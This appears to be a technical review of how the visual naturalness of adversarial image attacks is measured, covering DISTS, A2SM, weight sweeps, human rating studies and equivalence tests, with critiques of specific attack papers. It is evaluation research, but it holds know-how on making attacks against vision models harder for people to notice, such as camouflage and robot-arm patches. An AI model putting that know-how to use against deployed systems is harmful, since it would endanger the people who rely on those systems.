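LPIPS still compares features position by position, so it is strict about texture. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Image Quality Assessment* with two versions of a photograph of grass. One has visible JPEG damage, and the other shows a different patch of the same lawn. People prefer the second, but PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all give the damaged one a better score.

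Their alternative, DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity), uses 1,475 feature maps: 1,472 from VGG and the three colour channels of the picture itself. For each map it computes two scores with the same form as the factors in SSIM, but over the whole map instead of small windows. The texture score l compares the averages of the two maps, and the structure score s compares their variances and covariance. The distance is

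DISTS = 1 − Σ (α · l + β · s),

where the sum runs over all maps, and the weights α and β are positive and add up to one.

Ding and colleagues fitted the weights so that DISTS would match human quality ratings of distorted photographs and give a small distance between any two crops of the same texture. On a set of ten textures, each in 15 versions, its rank correlation with human judgments was 0.91, against 0.39 for LPIPS and 0.31 for SSIM. They built that test themselves to measure the ability they had trained for. On the two-way choices that Zhang and colleagues collected, DISTS and LPIPS scored nearly the same, at 68.9% and 69.2%.

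DISTS suits attacks that replace one area of fur, gravel or foliage with another, as a diffusion model often does when it redraws a picture. It also tolerates small shifts and stretches. However, it gives no map of where the damage is, and because it compares averages over the whole image, a flaw in one corner has little effect on the score.

### A measure trained on adversarial images

Most similarity measures come from research on compression, blur and image restoration. Liu, Zhou and colleagues collected human scores for adversarial images instead. They altered 400 photographs with 12 attacks on one classifier, Inception-V3, and kept the 10,586 images that misled it. Sixty people scored these images next to the originals, with 15 people scoring each image.

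The observers had five seconds to spot a difference. If they saw one, they graded how annoying it was, which gave a score below 0.8. If they saw none, they opened a map of the pixel differences and magnified it until they could see a difference. The more magnification they needed, up to 20 times, the higher the score.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues then trained a stealthiness measure, A2SM, to predict these scores. It extracts features from both images with two networks, one better at overall layout and the other at fine detail. It takes the difference between the features and gives more weight to regions where the change is strong or where the original has important content. It then scores each region and takes a weighted average. For the two versions of one photograph that PSNR ranked wrongly, A2SM gave 0.32 and 0.55, close to the human scores of 0.33 and 0.58.

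| Measure | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.657 |
| SSIM | 0.827 |
| ℓ2 | 0.885 |
| PSNR | 0.885 |
| AHIQ (an existing quality network), as published | 0.457 |
| AHIQ, retrained on the adversarial images | 0.972 |
| A2SM | 0.978 |

PSNR did better than SSIM overall, despite its error on that photograph. The rating procedure may have favored PSNR, since every score above 0.8 depends on a magnified map of pixel differences, which is close to what PSNR measures.

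The training data mattered far more than the design of the network. Retraining AHIQ raised it from last place in the table to within 0.006 of A2SM. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained A2SM on ordinary photographic distortions instead, its correlation fell to 0.875, slightly below PSNR. They split the images into training and test sets by photograph, so the same 12 attacks appear in both. A2SM may therefore do worse on an attack it has not seen. They recommend A2SM only for judging finished images, because a little extra noise can raise its score.

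### When closeness to the original is the wrong target

A similarity term makes sense if viewers aren't supposed to notice the alteration even when they compare the image with the original. If viewers will see only the altered image, and the attack works by changing something visible, the term should measure naturalness instead.

Relighting is the clearest case. The street photograph brightened by 40 levels has a PSNR of 16.1, far below the 28.35 of the noisy image that observers found annoying. A similarity term would push the attack toward a smaller change in brightness, which does not necessarily make the light more believable. It might also give the same score to a street with consistent shadows and one with shadows pointing toward the sun. DISTS does not solve this. When Ding and colleagues used it to recognise materials, most of its errors came from surfaces that looked different under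 new lighting or from a new angle.

Wrinkles move parts of a picture printed on cloth, so they probably don't line up with the flat original. According to Ding and colleagues, most measures that need an original fail badly on misaligned images, and aligning the images first takes a lot of computation. Using such a measure in an attack favours flatter cloth over more convincing folds.

An adversarial patch covers part of the scene with something new. On a table, the patch most similar to the original scene would copy the tabletop behind it, while an ordinary postcard would score badly on similarity. A patch can also be plainly visible without changing what the picture shows, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues leave patches out of their perceptual limit.

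Some attacks generate a picture from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. Liu, Zhou and colleagues point out that people then rely on everyday experience to judge how natural it looks. They mention two measures that other researchers have used, NIMA and FID. NIMA is a network that rates a single picture. FID compares the statistics of a collection of altered images with those of real ones, so it is a poor guide to any individual image.

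In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the appearance of a printed patch that makes a robot arm freeze or move wrongly when the patch is in view of the arm's camera. They cropped each scene to the patch and its surroundings so that the rest of the picture would not dilute the result. Two of their measures need no original image for comparison. NIQE computes how far the crop's statistics depart from those of natural images. The other uses CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, to compare the crop with the phrases "natural photo" and "synthetic photo".

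Two more measures look for specific flaws. Boundary seam energy is the average CIE76 colour difference between neighbouring pixels on either side of the patch's edge. Patch total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ inside the patch P:

TV(P) = average of |P(i+1, j) − P(i, j)| + average of |P(i, j+1) − P(i, j)|.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a plain grey patch scores 0 and a fine black-and-white checkerboard scores 2. Noisy patches also score high.

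A lower score on either measure does not always mean a more natural image. A photograph of a newspaper has a lot of variation, while a blank patch has the least possible. A real white card on a dark table has high seam energy because its edge is sharp. The measures are useful for catching noise and bad joins, but an attack that minimised them would produce a smooth patch in the colour of the table.

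Han and colleagues therefore also scored the same scenes without a patch, as a reference. They report that their patches, made with a diffusion model, scored closer to that reference than patches from three older attacks. The comparison used 80 crops per attack, but only eight different patches. It also included SSIM and DISTS measured against the scene without a patch; both penalise a patch simply for being there.

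### Blending two measures

The wrinkle attack by Hu and colleagues combines SSIM and LPIPS because, they argue, no single measure captures both local structure and overall appearance. The weight on 1 − LPIPS is α₁, and the weight on SSIM is 1 − α₁.

The blend weight α₁ determines which kind of wrinkle counts as close to the original. Suppose one wrinkled image has an SSIM of 0.60 and an LPIPS of 0.45, and another has an SSIM of 0.45 and an LPIPS of 0.30. The first image scores higher when α₁ is 0.3 (0.585 to 0.525), but the second scores higher when α₁ is 0.7 (0.625 to 0.565).

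Hu and colleagues tested several values of α₁ against one victim model, EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14. GPT-4o's naturalness score varied more than the attack success rate, which barely changed. They chose 0.7, which gave the best GPT-4o score with a competitive success rate.

The steady success rate is consistent with the fitness rule, which ranks every success above every failure regardless of α₁. The preference for LPIPS is also plausible, since SSIM penalizes displaced pixels especially heavily.

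But the value of 0.7 may not carry over to other attacks or victim models. GPT-4o also scored naturalness in the main comparison with other attacks, so the blend was tuned to the same model that later rated the results. Both parts of the blend measure closeness to the unwrinkled picture, so it doesn't measure whether the folds look real at any value of α₁.

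## Varying the weight and reading the result

A perceptual weight has no fixed meaning, so an evaluator has to learn its effect by running the attack at many values and recording how often it succeeds and how natural the images look. Plotting success against naturalness gives the trade-off curve. Some attack designers have chosen a weight after trying only two or three values or looking at only a handful of sample pictures.

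### Running a sweep

1. Fix the pictures, the victim model and every setting of the attack except the weight.
2. Run the attack with the weight at zero, then at values a factor of ten apart: 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Add closer values where the results change fastest.
3. Repeat each setting with at least three random seeds.
4. For each picture, record whether the victim model erred, how natural the image looks, and the value of each term in the objective.
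5. Plot success against naturalness, with one labelled point per weight, and join the points in order of weight.

Evaluators varying the perceptual weight can easily overlook how many optimisation steps the attack runs. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that alters an image by changing a generative model's compressed code for it. More steps steadily raised its success on unfamiliar models but worsened LPIPS and FID, much as a lower perceptual weight would. If an evaluator allows more steps at high weights to make up for lost successes, the curve mixes the effects of weight and step count.

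The other weights in the objective have to stay fixed too. *PhaseBreak* (2026) tests a method that alters pictures to stop video generators from animating them. The method's objective has six weights, and the sweep varies each one while keeping the other five at their default values. But the plots show only the strength of the attack, not how each weight affects the pictures' appearance.

The range of weights is wide enough if the lowest gives almost the same result as a weight of zero and the highest makes the attack fail on nearly every picture. Some attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, search for a separate constant for each picture, so they have no common weight to vary. An evaluator can vary the margin κ or a similarity budget instead.

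Running the search with new seeds shows how much the results depend on chance in the search, but it doesn't make up for a small set of pictures. With 300 pictures and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points. Two settings tested on separate sets of that size would have to differ by about 8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Testing both settings on the same pictures makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose a higher weight turns 20 of the 300 pictures from successes into failures and 8 from failures into successes. The success rate falls by 4 points, with a standard error of about 1.75 points.

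Naturalness scores also need careful reading, because the set of successful images changes with the weight. Suppose an attack succeeds on four pictures at a low weight, with naturalness scores of 3.5, 3.5, 2.0 and 2.0. At a higher weight, it fails on the last two and produces the same images as before for the first two. The average score of the successful images rises from 2.75 to 3.5, although neither remaining image looks better.

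*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) avoids this problem when it compares attacks with and without a cap on the change to any one pixel. It computes success on a fixed set of 766 images that the model first classified correctly, but compares LPIPS and DISTS only on images where both versions succeeded. The capped images were still closer to their originals, so the improvement did not come merely from excluding difficult images. A weight sweep can likewise compare only the images on which the attack succeeds at every weight. These tend to be the easy ones, so it also helps to report the average over all attacked images.

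A full sweep can take a lot of computing time. The relighting attack by Liu and colleagues takes about 40 GPU minutes per picture, so seven weights, three seeds and 300 pictures would take 4,200 GPU hours. With 50 pictures, the sweep would take 700. For a sweep of any size, the evaluator should choose the weight on one set of pictures and report results on another, because the best of several noisy settings usually comes out ahead partly by luck.

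### What the curve should look like

If the attack solved its weighted sum exactly, raising the weight could never make the attack stronger. Write A(x) for the attack loss, where lower means a stronger attack, and S(x) for the visual distance from the original. Let a be the best image at weight w, and b the best image at a higher weight v. Each image does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

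A(a) + w · S(a) ≤ A(b) + w · S(b)

A(b) + v · S(b) ≤ A(a) + v · S(a).

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves (v − w) · (S(b) − S(a)) ≤ 0, so b is at least as close to the original as a. The first line then gives A(b) ≥ A(a), so b is no stronger as an attack.

A measured curve can still move the other way if the search missed the best image, the objective contains a third term, or the recorded measures differ from the ones the attack optimised. A small difference may also be due to chance.

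Once the curve is available, someone still has to choose a point on it. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, propose taking the smallest LPIPS weight that keeps the image's class clear to people for most images. They needed such a rule because they were training classifiers to resist large pixel changes. Attacks on classifiers of this kind can alter what a picture shows. At an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, for example, a frog may start to look like a deer, and training the classifier to call it a frog would be a mistake. Their attack therefore maximises

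L(x′) − λ · LPIPS(x, x′),

where L is the classifier's loss on the true label. In their example pictures, a λ of 1 kept the original content recognisable, even at budgets of 24/255 and 32/255. With a λ of 2, the classifier gave the right label again, so the attack had failed. The useful range can evidently be narrow, and steps of a factor of ten may be too coarse to find its edges.

The rule keeps as much attack strength as possible without changing the content. It doesn't ensure that the image looks natural, since a frog covered in coloured noise is still recognisable as a frog. An evaluator who cares about naturalness could set a minimum naturalness score and keep as much attack strength as that score allows.

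The result also depends on the network used to compute LPIPS. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS computed with the usual AlexNet could not separate images that had changed class from those that had not, while LPIPS computed with an attack-resistant classifier could. They also raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 during training as the budget grew from 12/255 to 16/255, so the value of 1 applies to the larger budgets. A result that holds for most images may also fail for a recognisable group. Low-contrast images lost their original class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones, so they are worth checking separately.

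### A vehicle pattern with two perceptual weights

Xie and colleagues call their vehicle camouflage UYE, after the title of their paper, *Unnoticed Yet Effective*. They varied two perceptual weights and recorded both detection and naturalness. UYE minimises

L_iou + L_attn + δ · L_dif + λ · L_per + μ · L_smo.

The first two terms make up the attack. They use a map of the image regions that most influence DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and fall as the map shifts from the vehicle to the background. L_dif is the distance from a starting pattern that matches the surroundings. L_per falls as a trained evaluator's naturalness score rises. The last term discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and its weight is fixed at 10⁻⁴.

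Xie and colleagues tested each pattern on three object detectors. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how reliably a detector finds the vehicles without false alarms. A lower score means a stronger attack. GPT-4o scored naturalness out of 10, with higher scores meaning more natural. DeepGaze, a network that predicts where people look, estimated how much attention the vehicle would draw, with lower estimates being better.

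| δ | λ | GPT-4o score | DeepGaze | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | GroundingDINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.784 | 0.395 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.040 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 6.317 | 0.393 | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.144 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 6.449 | 0.387 | 0.380 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 4.629 | 0.365 | 0.317 | 0.385 | 0.141 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 5.855 | 0.360 | 0.218 | 0.277 | 0.120 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 5.566 | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.469 | 0.224 |
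| 10⁻² | 0.1 | 5.573 | 0.284 | 0.439 | 0.539 | 0.323 |

With δ at 0, the results show the usual trade-off between naturalness and attack success, but the naturalness gained per unit of precision falls sharply as λ rises. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 adds 2.533 points to the GPT-4o naturalness score and 0.156 to YOLOv8's precision, or 0.16 points per 0.01 of precision. Raising it to 0.2 adds only another 0.132 points and 0.100 of precision, or 0.013 points per 0.01. The ratio for the second step is about a twelfth of the ratio for the first on YOLOv8, a seventeenth on GroundingDINO and a thirtieth on Co-DETR.

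YOLOv8's precision on the unpainted vehicle was 0.556. The pattern lowered it by 0.432 with λ at 0, by 0.276 with λ at 0.1 and by 0.176 with λ at 0.2. The second increase in λ removed more than a third of the remaining reduction but barely raised the score. The sweep is too coarse to find the best compromise. About 95% of the total gain in score comes between 0 and 0.1, and a λ of 0.01 or 0.03 might have achieved most of that gain while weakening the attack less.

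With δ at 10⁻⁴, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 improves every result in the table. YOLOv8's precision falls from 0.317 to 0.218, and the GPT-4o score rises from 4.629 to 5.855. The other two detectors also do worse, and the DeepGaze score improves slightly.

A third term in the objective can produce this result. When λ rises, the inequality above applies to the sum of all the other terms, so the attack loss can fall if the distance from the starting pattern grows. Suppose the attack loss drops from 1.0 to 0.8 while δ · L_dif rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The attack is stronger, even though the sum rises from 1.3 to 1.4, as the inequality requires. With λ at 0.1, the evaluator's score would have to rise by at least one point to offset that increase. GPT-4o's score rose by 1.2, so the sizes are plausible. The naturalness term may have moved the pattern away from a starting point that was weakening the attack.

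The results with δ at 0 support this explanation. Without the tie to the starting pattern, the same increase in λ weakened the attack on all three detectors. If the naturalness term simply made patterns work better on unfamiliar detectors, it should probably have helped when δ was 0 too.

Other causes may have contributed. UYE optimises DINOv2's attention map and doesn't use the detectors' precision, so a pattern that does slightly worse on the map can do better on YOLOv8. The search may also have stopped at a poorer pattern when λ was 0. The agreement between the three detectors doesn't rule out a lucky run, because all three were tested on the same two patterns. Recording each term of the objective over several seeds would separate these explanations. The higher score may not mean that people would find the pattern more natural, since UYE optimised the pattern using a network trained to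 predict GPT-4o's scores.

Xie and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed δ, a suitable increase in λ improves both attack and naturalness. This is true at δ = 10⁻⁴ but not at δ = 0. They also conclude that increasing δ at a fixed λ makes both worse. When δ rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, the attack weakens on all three detectors and the GPT-4o score falls, but the DeepGaze score improves from 0.360 to 0.326. A pattern closer to its surroundings apparently draws less attention without getting a higher naturalness rating from GPT-4o.

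They chose a δ of 10⁻⁴ and a λ of 0.1 as the best balance. On Co-DETR, however, the pattern with the same λ and no δ had lower precision (0.171 against 0.277) and a higher GPT-4o score (6.317 against 5.855). The chosen setting does better on YOLOv8, GroundingDINO and DeepGaze. The best weight therefore depends on the victim model and the measure of appearance that the evaluator cares about. A sweep of λ at either value of δ would have given a misleading account of the results at the other, so varying the weights one at a time is risky.

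### A weight that moved results the wrong way

In the wrinkle attack by Hu and colleagues, a larger perceptual weight α₂ generally raised the attack success rate and clearly lowered the GPT-4o score. They attribute both changes to the weight and recommend 0.3 as a compromise, but their formula suggests the opposite effect. When an image fails as an attack, the formula weights similarity by α₂ and the attack score by 1 − α₂, so a larger α₂ should favour gentler wrinkles and make successes harder to find.

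The simplest explanation for both trends is a reversed label. If the program multiplied the attack score by α₂ and the similarity by 1 − α₂, a larger α₂ would push the search toward stronger wrinkles. More images would mislead the model, and the average image would probably look worse. The recommended 0.3 would also give similarity 70% of the formula's weight instead of 30%.

The search log could show which formula was used. For a failed candidate with an attack score of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.4, with α₂ at 0.3, the printed formula gives a fitness of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, while the reversed one gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

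Another possible explanation is that α₂ acts only on failed images, so its effect on the final image is indirect and probably weak. A larger α₂ could sometimes help the attack, because the attack score depends only on the model's confidence in the true label. Suppose one failed image leaves the true label at 30% and the next most likely label at 10%, while a less altered one leaves them at 40% and 38%. The second image is closer to an error despite its worse attack score, and a larger α₂ might keep it and lead to a success sooner. Nothing suggests that this happens often enough to reverse the trend, though, and an earlier success would leave more of the 350 evaluations for improving similarity.

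Similarity to the original also differs from naturalness, so a larger α₂ might bring the picture closer to its flat original in SSIM and LPIPS while making the folds less believable, as rated by GPT-4o. This could explain the lower scores but not the higher success rate. Plotting the average similarity alongside the GPT-4o score would test this explanation, which fails if similarity also falls as α₂ rises.

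Chance is harder to rule out. Hu and colleagues ran this sweep on one victim model, EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14, and their discussion of it mentions no repeated runs. In their main experiment, random wrinkles lowered that model's accuracy from 98% to 75%, and the full search lowered it to 66%. The full search gained only 9 points over random wrinkles, and changing how it ranks its failures may well move the result by less. With 300 pictures and a success rate of about a third, the 95% margin on a single measurement is 5 points. One coincidence could also explain both trends, since a run that happened to find more successes would probably include more badly distorted pictures. Still, chance alone rarely produces a clear drop over several settings.

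A reversed label is the best explanation, but confirming it would require checking the program or a log. Until then, a value of 0.3 is not safe to copy, because it may be the weight on the attack.

### A weight chosen from sample pictures

Liu and colleagues set the perceptual weight, α, to 0.1 in their relighting attack, Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA). They chose this value from sample pictures relit at several values of α and labelled with OpenCLIP's predictions, judging that it gave both high naturalness and an effective attack. A handful of pictures can reveal an obviously bad setting, such as one that overexposes the scene, but can't show how the success rate or average naturalness changes with the weight. A different handful might also have led to another choice.

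There is a more basic problem in the printed objective,

L_Adv + α · L_Perc + β · L_Dis.

L_Adv is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true label, so it rises as the attack gets stronger. L_Perc measures the image's visual distance from the original, and L_Dis rises when the virtual lamps are too close together. Liu and colleagues want a high L_Adv and low values for the other two, but their formula adds all three. Maximising the sum therefore rewards visual damage and crowded lamps, while minimising it keeps the picture similar and the lamps spread out but makes the model more confident in the right answer.

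The paper gives instructions for both maximising and minimising. The attack's goal is to find the lighting that maximises L_Adv, but the algorithm sorts the total losses in ascending order, as is usual when minimising. The supplement that Liu and colleagues published with the version for ICCV, a computer vision conference, maximises the full sum with the same plus signs. Maximising L_Adv − α · L_Perc − β · L_Dis instead fixes both problems.

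Optimised lighting misled the models much more often than random lighting, so the program can hardly have been minimising L_Adv. It may have used the correct signs and the paper misprinted them, or it may have maximised the sum as printed and so rewarded changes in appearance. The naturalness scores cannot show which happened, because stronger attacks tend to look worse in either case. A short test could distinguish the two by raising α to 10 and checking whether the average L_Perc falls or rises.

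The size of α is also uncertain. The printed attack loss computes probabilities directly from CLIP's cosine similarities between the image and each label, whereas CLIP classifiers normally multiply these similarities by about 100 before computing probabilities. Suppose the true label's similarity falls from 0.30 to 0.20 while the other 79 labels stay at 0.20. The loss rises by about 0.1 without the multiplication and by 4.4 with it, so the same α of 0.1 would carry about 44 times as much weight without the multiplication. The printed perceptual term adds to the uncertainty because it is a plain sum of squared feature differences, without the scaling and averaging in standard LPIPS.

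### Random settings as a reference point

Both the lighting and the wrinkle attack change the picture heavily before any optimisation. Their designers also tested randomly chosen settings, which show how much of the damage comes from the transformation itself and how much from the search. For OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the results were:

| Images | Model accuracy | GPT-4o score (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
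| Untouched | 97% | 3.65 |
| ITA, random lamps | 71% | 2.56 |
| ITA, optimised lamps | 46% | 2.11 |
| Random wrinkles | 52% | 2.71 |
| Optimised wrinkles | 43% | 2.29 |

Random lamps lowered accuracy by 26 points, and optimising them lowered it by another 25 while reducing naturalness by a further 0.45. For wrinkles, random settings accounted for 45 of the 54 points of lost accuracy. The search accounted for the other 9 and reduced naturalness by 0.42. Optimisation therefore lowered accuracy by about 56 points per point of naturalness lost for ITA, and by about 21 for wrinkles.

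These ratios describe only the search in each attack. Random wrinkles left the model with 52% accuracy, close to the 46% under optimised lamps, and GPT-4o rated the wrinkles more natural (2.71 against 2.11). ITA's random settings were weaker, so its search had more room to improve on them.

On the other three CLIP models, optimisation also lowered both accuracy and naturalness. For wrinkles, accuracy fell by 9 to 11 points on all four models, but naturalness fell by between 0.08 and 0.42. The ratio of accuracy lost to naturalness lost on OpenCLIP would therefore be a poor guide to the other models.

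The random settings also help explain a flat trade-off curve. The wrinkle attack keeps each setting within a fixed range, such as 0.4 to 0.8 for the strength of the largest folds, so even a very large perceptual weight cannot flatten them completely. In ITA, every picture passes through the relighting model, which can damage its appearance even when the lamps are gentle. If naturalness stops improving as the weight rises, the evaluator should widen the allowed ranges or improve the rendering before trying larger weights.

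An attack that rebuilds pictures with a generative model needs a similar control. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, encoding and decoding the pictures without any optimisation gave an average success rate of 10.2%. A trade-off curve should include that point along with the untouched pictures, so that readers don't attribute errors caused by the rebuilding to the perceptual weight or the search.

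## Collecting human ratings as the reference

Most of the naturalness scores in the comparisons so far came from GPT-4o. An evaluator can trust such scores only if they agree with human ratings, which attack designers often don't collect. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks and found that the designers of 20 called their results natural or stealthy. The designers ran no experiment to support the claim for 11 of those 20, and they asked people about only five. The number without an experiment may be higher, because *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness* gives no evaluation method for 14 of the 20. Besides the five attacks that people judged, that leaves one, for which the designers used SSIM and a colour distance.

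The five human studies also measured different things. In one, participants only named the object they saw, which shows whether it was still recognizable but not whether the image looked natural. Others asked for a yes-or-no judgment of realism, a score from 1 to 10, or a ranking of several patches, which puts one patch first even if they all look fake.

Some designers argue that their pattern looks natural because it imitates a natural picture, such as a cat or a flower. Li and colleagues tested this with 28 people. Half compared ten pictures shown alone and favoured a flower, a bird and a cat. The other half judged which picture would look more natural on a car and chose the cat, a dog and the cartoon character Pikachu, so using a natural picture doesn't guarantee that the car will look natural.

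### Rating vehicles in a driving simulator

Li and colleagues built a dataset called PAN (Physical Attack Naturalness) to compare attacks on equal terms. It contains 2,688 images of a vehicle in the driving simulator CARLA. The vehicle appears in seven versions: one clean, one painted with a harmless picture, and five each covered with the pattern from a different attack. Each version appears in 384 settings, which combine two backgrounds, day and night, three distances and 32 viewing angles.

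The raters were 126 people from a university campus, with an average age of 22. They looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then scored it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) on a dark screen. Each person rated 320 images, which gave every image 15 ratings.

The clean vehicle averaged 3.93, and the most natural attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77. The clean vehicle's score is a better baseline for MeshAdv than a perfect 5, which even an unaltered car in this simulator doesn't reach. Li and colleagues asked whether the picture was "natural and beautiful", so a low score could mean that the car looked suspicious or just ugly. PAN comes closest to measuring whether an object looks out of place in its scene, but its scores also reflect taste.

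Viewing conditions affected naturalness more than the picture in the pattern did. Changing the light, distance or angle raised naturalness by up to 35%, while replacing an attack's picture with the cat raised it by at most 8%. An attack called UPC looked more natural than one called AdvCam over the whole dataset, but less natural from ten metres away. A designer can therefore make either attack look more natural by choosing which views to show. To prevent this, Li and colleagues propose a short test that uses ten fixed views of each pattern from five metres in daylight.

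Individual raters agreed only weakly. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between images, was 0.22. It rose to 0.34 after Li and colleagues removed three people who had given the same score more than 80% of the time, along with the ratings that fitted worst with the rest. Part of that rise is automatic, since discarding disagreement increases agreement. Averaging helps much more. If r is the agreement for single ratings, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

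kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

When r is 0.34 and each image has ten ratings, the minimum Li et al. kept, the reliability is about 0.84. A score from one or two colleagues is a poor substitute for a panel, even if they are careful.

In the gaze recordings, people looked more at the vehicle, and their gaze was more tightly clustered, when they found the pattern less natural. But their gaze was not distinctive for DAS, an attack designed to escape human attention.

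### A definition of imperceptibility

PAN shows that the attacks look worse than a clean car, but it doesn't say how small the difference would have to be for an attack to count as imperceptible. Fazlija and colleagues set such a limit in SCOOTER, a protocol for rating unrestricted attacks. If R(x) is a person's rating of how real the picture x looks, an attack is imperceptible within a tolerance Δ when

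|average R(x′) − average R(x)| ≤ Δ,

where x′ is an altered picture and x a real one from the same collection. SCOOTER sets the tolerance at 0.2 on its scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

The definition uses average ratings over a collection, so it guarantees nothing about any single image. An attack would meet it if half its images scored one point below the real photographs and half scored one point above. An evaluator concerned about the worst images should also look at the spread of ratings.

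### Screening the raters

SCOOTER recruits people through Prolific, an online service for paid studies, and takes them through four steps:

1. **Colour vision.** Participants who report normal colour vision and fluent English read five test images, most with a digit hidden among coloured dots. One mistake rules them out.
2. **Comprehension.** They read a short explanation of how people modify photographs, then pick the modified image in six pairs. They need at least five right. The researchers made these examples by hand in a photo editor, so participants don't learn to recognise a particular attack.
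3. **Ratings.** Each participant rates 50 real images, 50 altered ones and six attention checks, one at a time and without the originals. The program draws the images at random for each person.
4. **Attention.** Three of the checks are badly distorted pictures that participants should rate −1 or −2. The other three contain a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Two failures out of six rule a person out.

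Across six studies, 346 people passed every step. Another 104 failed the colour test, 117 failed the comprehension check and 25 failed the attention checks. Many of those who failed the colour test never chose the option "I don't see a digit", so some were probably careless rather than colour-blind.

Strict screening matters here because careless raters make an attack look better, whereas in most experiments they hide the effect researchers hope to find. Someone who clicks at random gives real and altered images the same average score. If the true gap is 0.22 and a tenth of the raters click at random, the measured gap shrinks to about 0.198, which is inside the tolerance. Colour-blind raters have a similar effect when the attack recolours pictures.

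Fazlija and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind in their own data. In one study, they let seven people continue after getting only four of six pairs right. Including those seven would have reduced the gap between real and altered images from 2.59 to 2.54 points.

Participants also know that some images are modified, and correct answers move them up a leaderboard. SCOOTER therefore measures what alert people can detect, which is a harder test for an attack than a casual glance at a web page.

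### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

A study with 50 participants produces 5,000 ratings of real and altered images, but they are not 5,000 independent pieces of evidence. Some people are suspicious of everything, and some photographs look odd to everyone. A linear mixed-effects model allows for both. In its simplest form it is

rating = a − D · altered + person + image + error,

where "altered" is 1 for an altered image and 0 for a real one, and "person" and "image" are adjustments for each participant and each picture. D is the average gap between real and altered images. The model estimates D along with its standard error s, which would come out too small if the analysis treated every rating as independent.

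The usual next step is to test whether D differs from zero. Suppose a small study finds a gap of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.4. The p-value is about 0.21, so the difference is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.28 to 1.28, and a gap of more than one point would be obvious, so the study has too little data to rule out a visible difference. A non-significant result therefore does not prove imperceptibility, and the smallest and noisiest studies are the most likely to produce one.

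In a very large study, a gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter for most purposes, such as a gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02 (p = 0.01).

Fazlija and colleagues use two one-sided tests (TOST) instead. The procedure starts from the assumption that the gap is larger than the tolerance, and the data have to rule that out in both directions. With a tolerance of 0.2 and plenty of data, an attack passes at the 5% level if

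(D + 0.2) / s > 1.645 and (0.2 − D) / s > 1.645.

A study that passes the left-hand test rules out that altered images look more real than real images by 0.2 or more. A study that passes the right-hand test rules out a difference of 0.2 or more in the other direction. The small study fails because (0.2 − 0.5) / 0.4 is −0.75. The large study passes both tests, with values of 12.5 and 7.5.

An attack passes both tests exactly when the 90% confidence interval for D lies inside ±0.2. If the measured gap is 0.1, for example, the study must be precise enough that the standard error is below about 0.06. Collecting more ratings therefore helps a good attack pass, whereas under the usual test it would only increase the risk of a significant difference.

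### Where the margin comes from

The tolerance of 0.2 reflects how much the score of real photographs changes when the raters change. Fazlija and colleagues' first three studies had 61 to 74 participants each. From each study, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 people and computed each group's average rating of the real images. In the study with the widest spread, the average across all participants was 0.921, and the group averages ranged from 0.748 to 1.114. The most extreme group was 0.193 away from the full average, and they set the tolerance at 0.2.

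Groups of 50 drawn from the same 74 people share many members, so their averages vary less than those of newly recruited groups would. But the most extreme of 50 million draws is very unusual. After correcting for the overlap, the average of a new group of 50 has a standard deviation of about 0.06. A margin of 0.2 is about three standard deviations, which is a sensible allowance for chance.

The 0.2 margin still reflects noise, not how large a difference matters to people. A gap of 0.2 means that about one rating in five moves by one step on the scale, for instance from "probably real" to "unsure". Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. An evaluator who picks a different margin should set it before collecting ratings, since almost any attack can pass if the margin is wide enough.

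### Six attacks, none of them imperceptible

Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks on a ResNet-50 classifier trained to resist small pixel changes. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models. Participants saw only altered images that had misled the classifier.

| Attack | How it alters the picture | People | Altered images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
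| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 74 | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.984 |
| cAdv | Recolours selected regions | 61 | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.593 |
| NCF | Recolours regions from realistic palettes | 61 | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.716 |
| DiffAttack | Changes edges and textures, mostly in the background | 50 | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.386 |
| AdvPP | Sharpens edges and deforms backgrounds | 50 | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.106 |
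| ACA | Redraws the whole picture | 50 | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.870 |

Every attack failed the equivalence test. Even for AdvPP, the gap was more than five times the margin. Failing the test doesn't by itself prove that a visible difference exists, but the p-values here are very strong evidence of one. The p-value for the right-hand test rounded to 1.000 for all six attacks, and the p-value for the opposite claim, that the gap exceeds 0.2, is one minus that figure.

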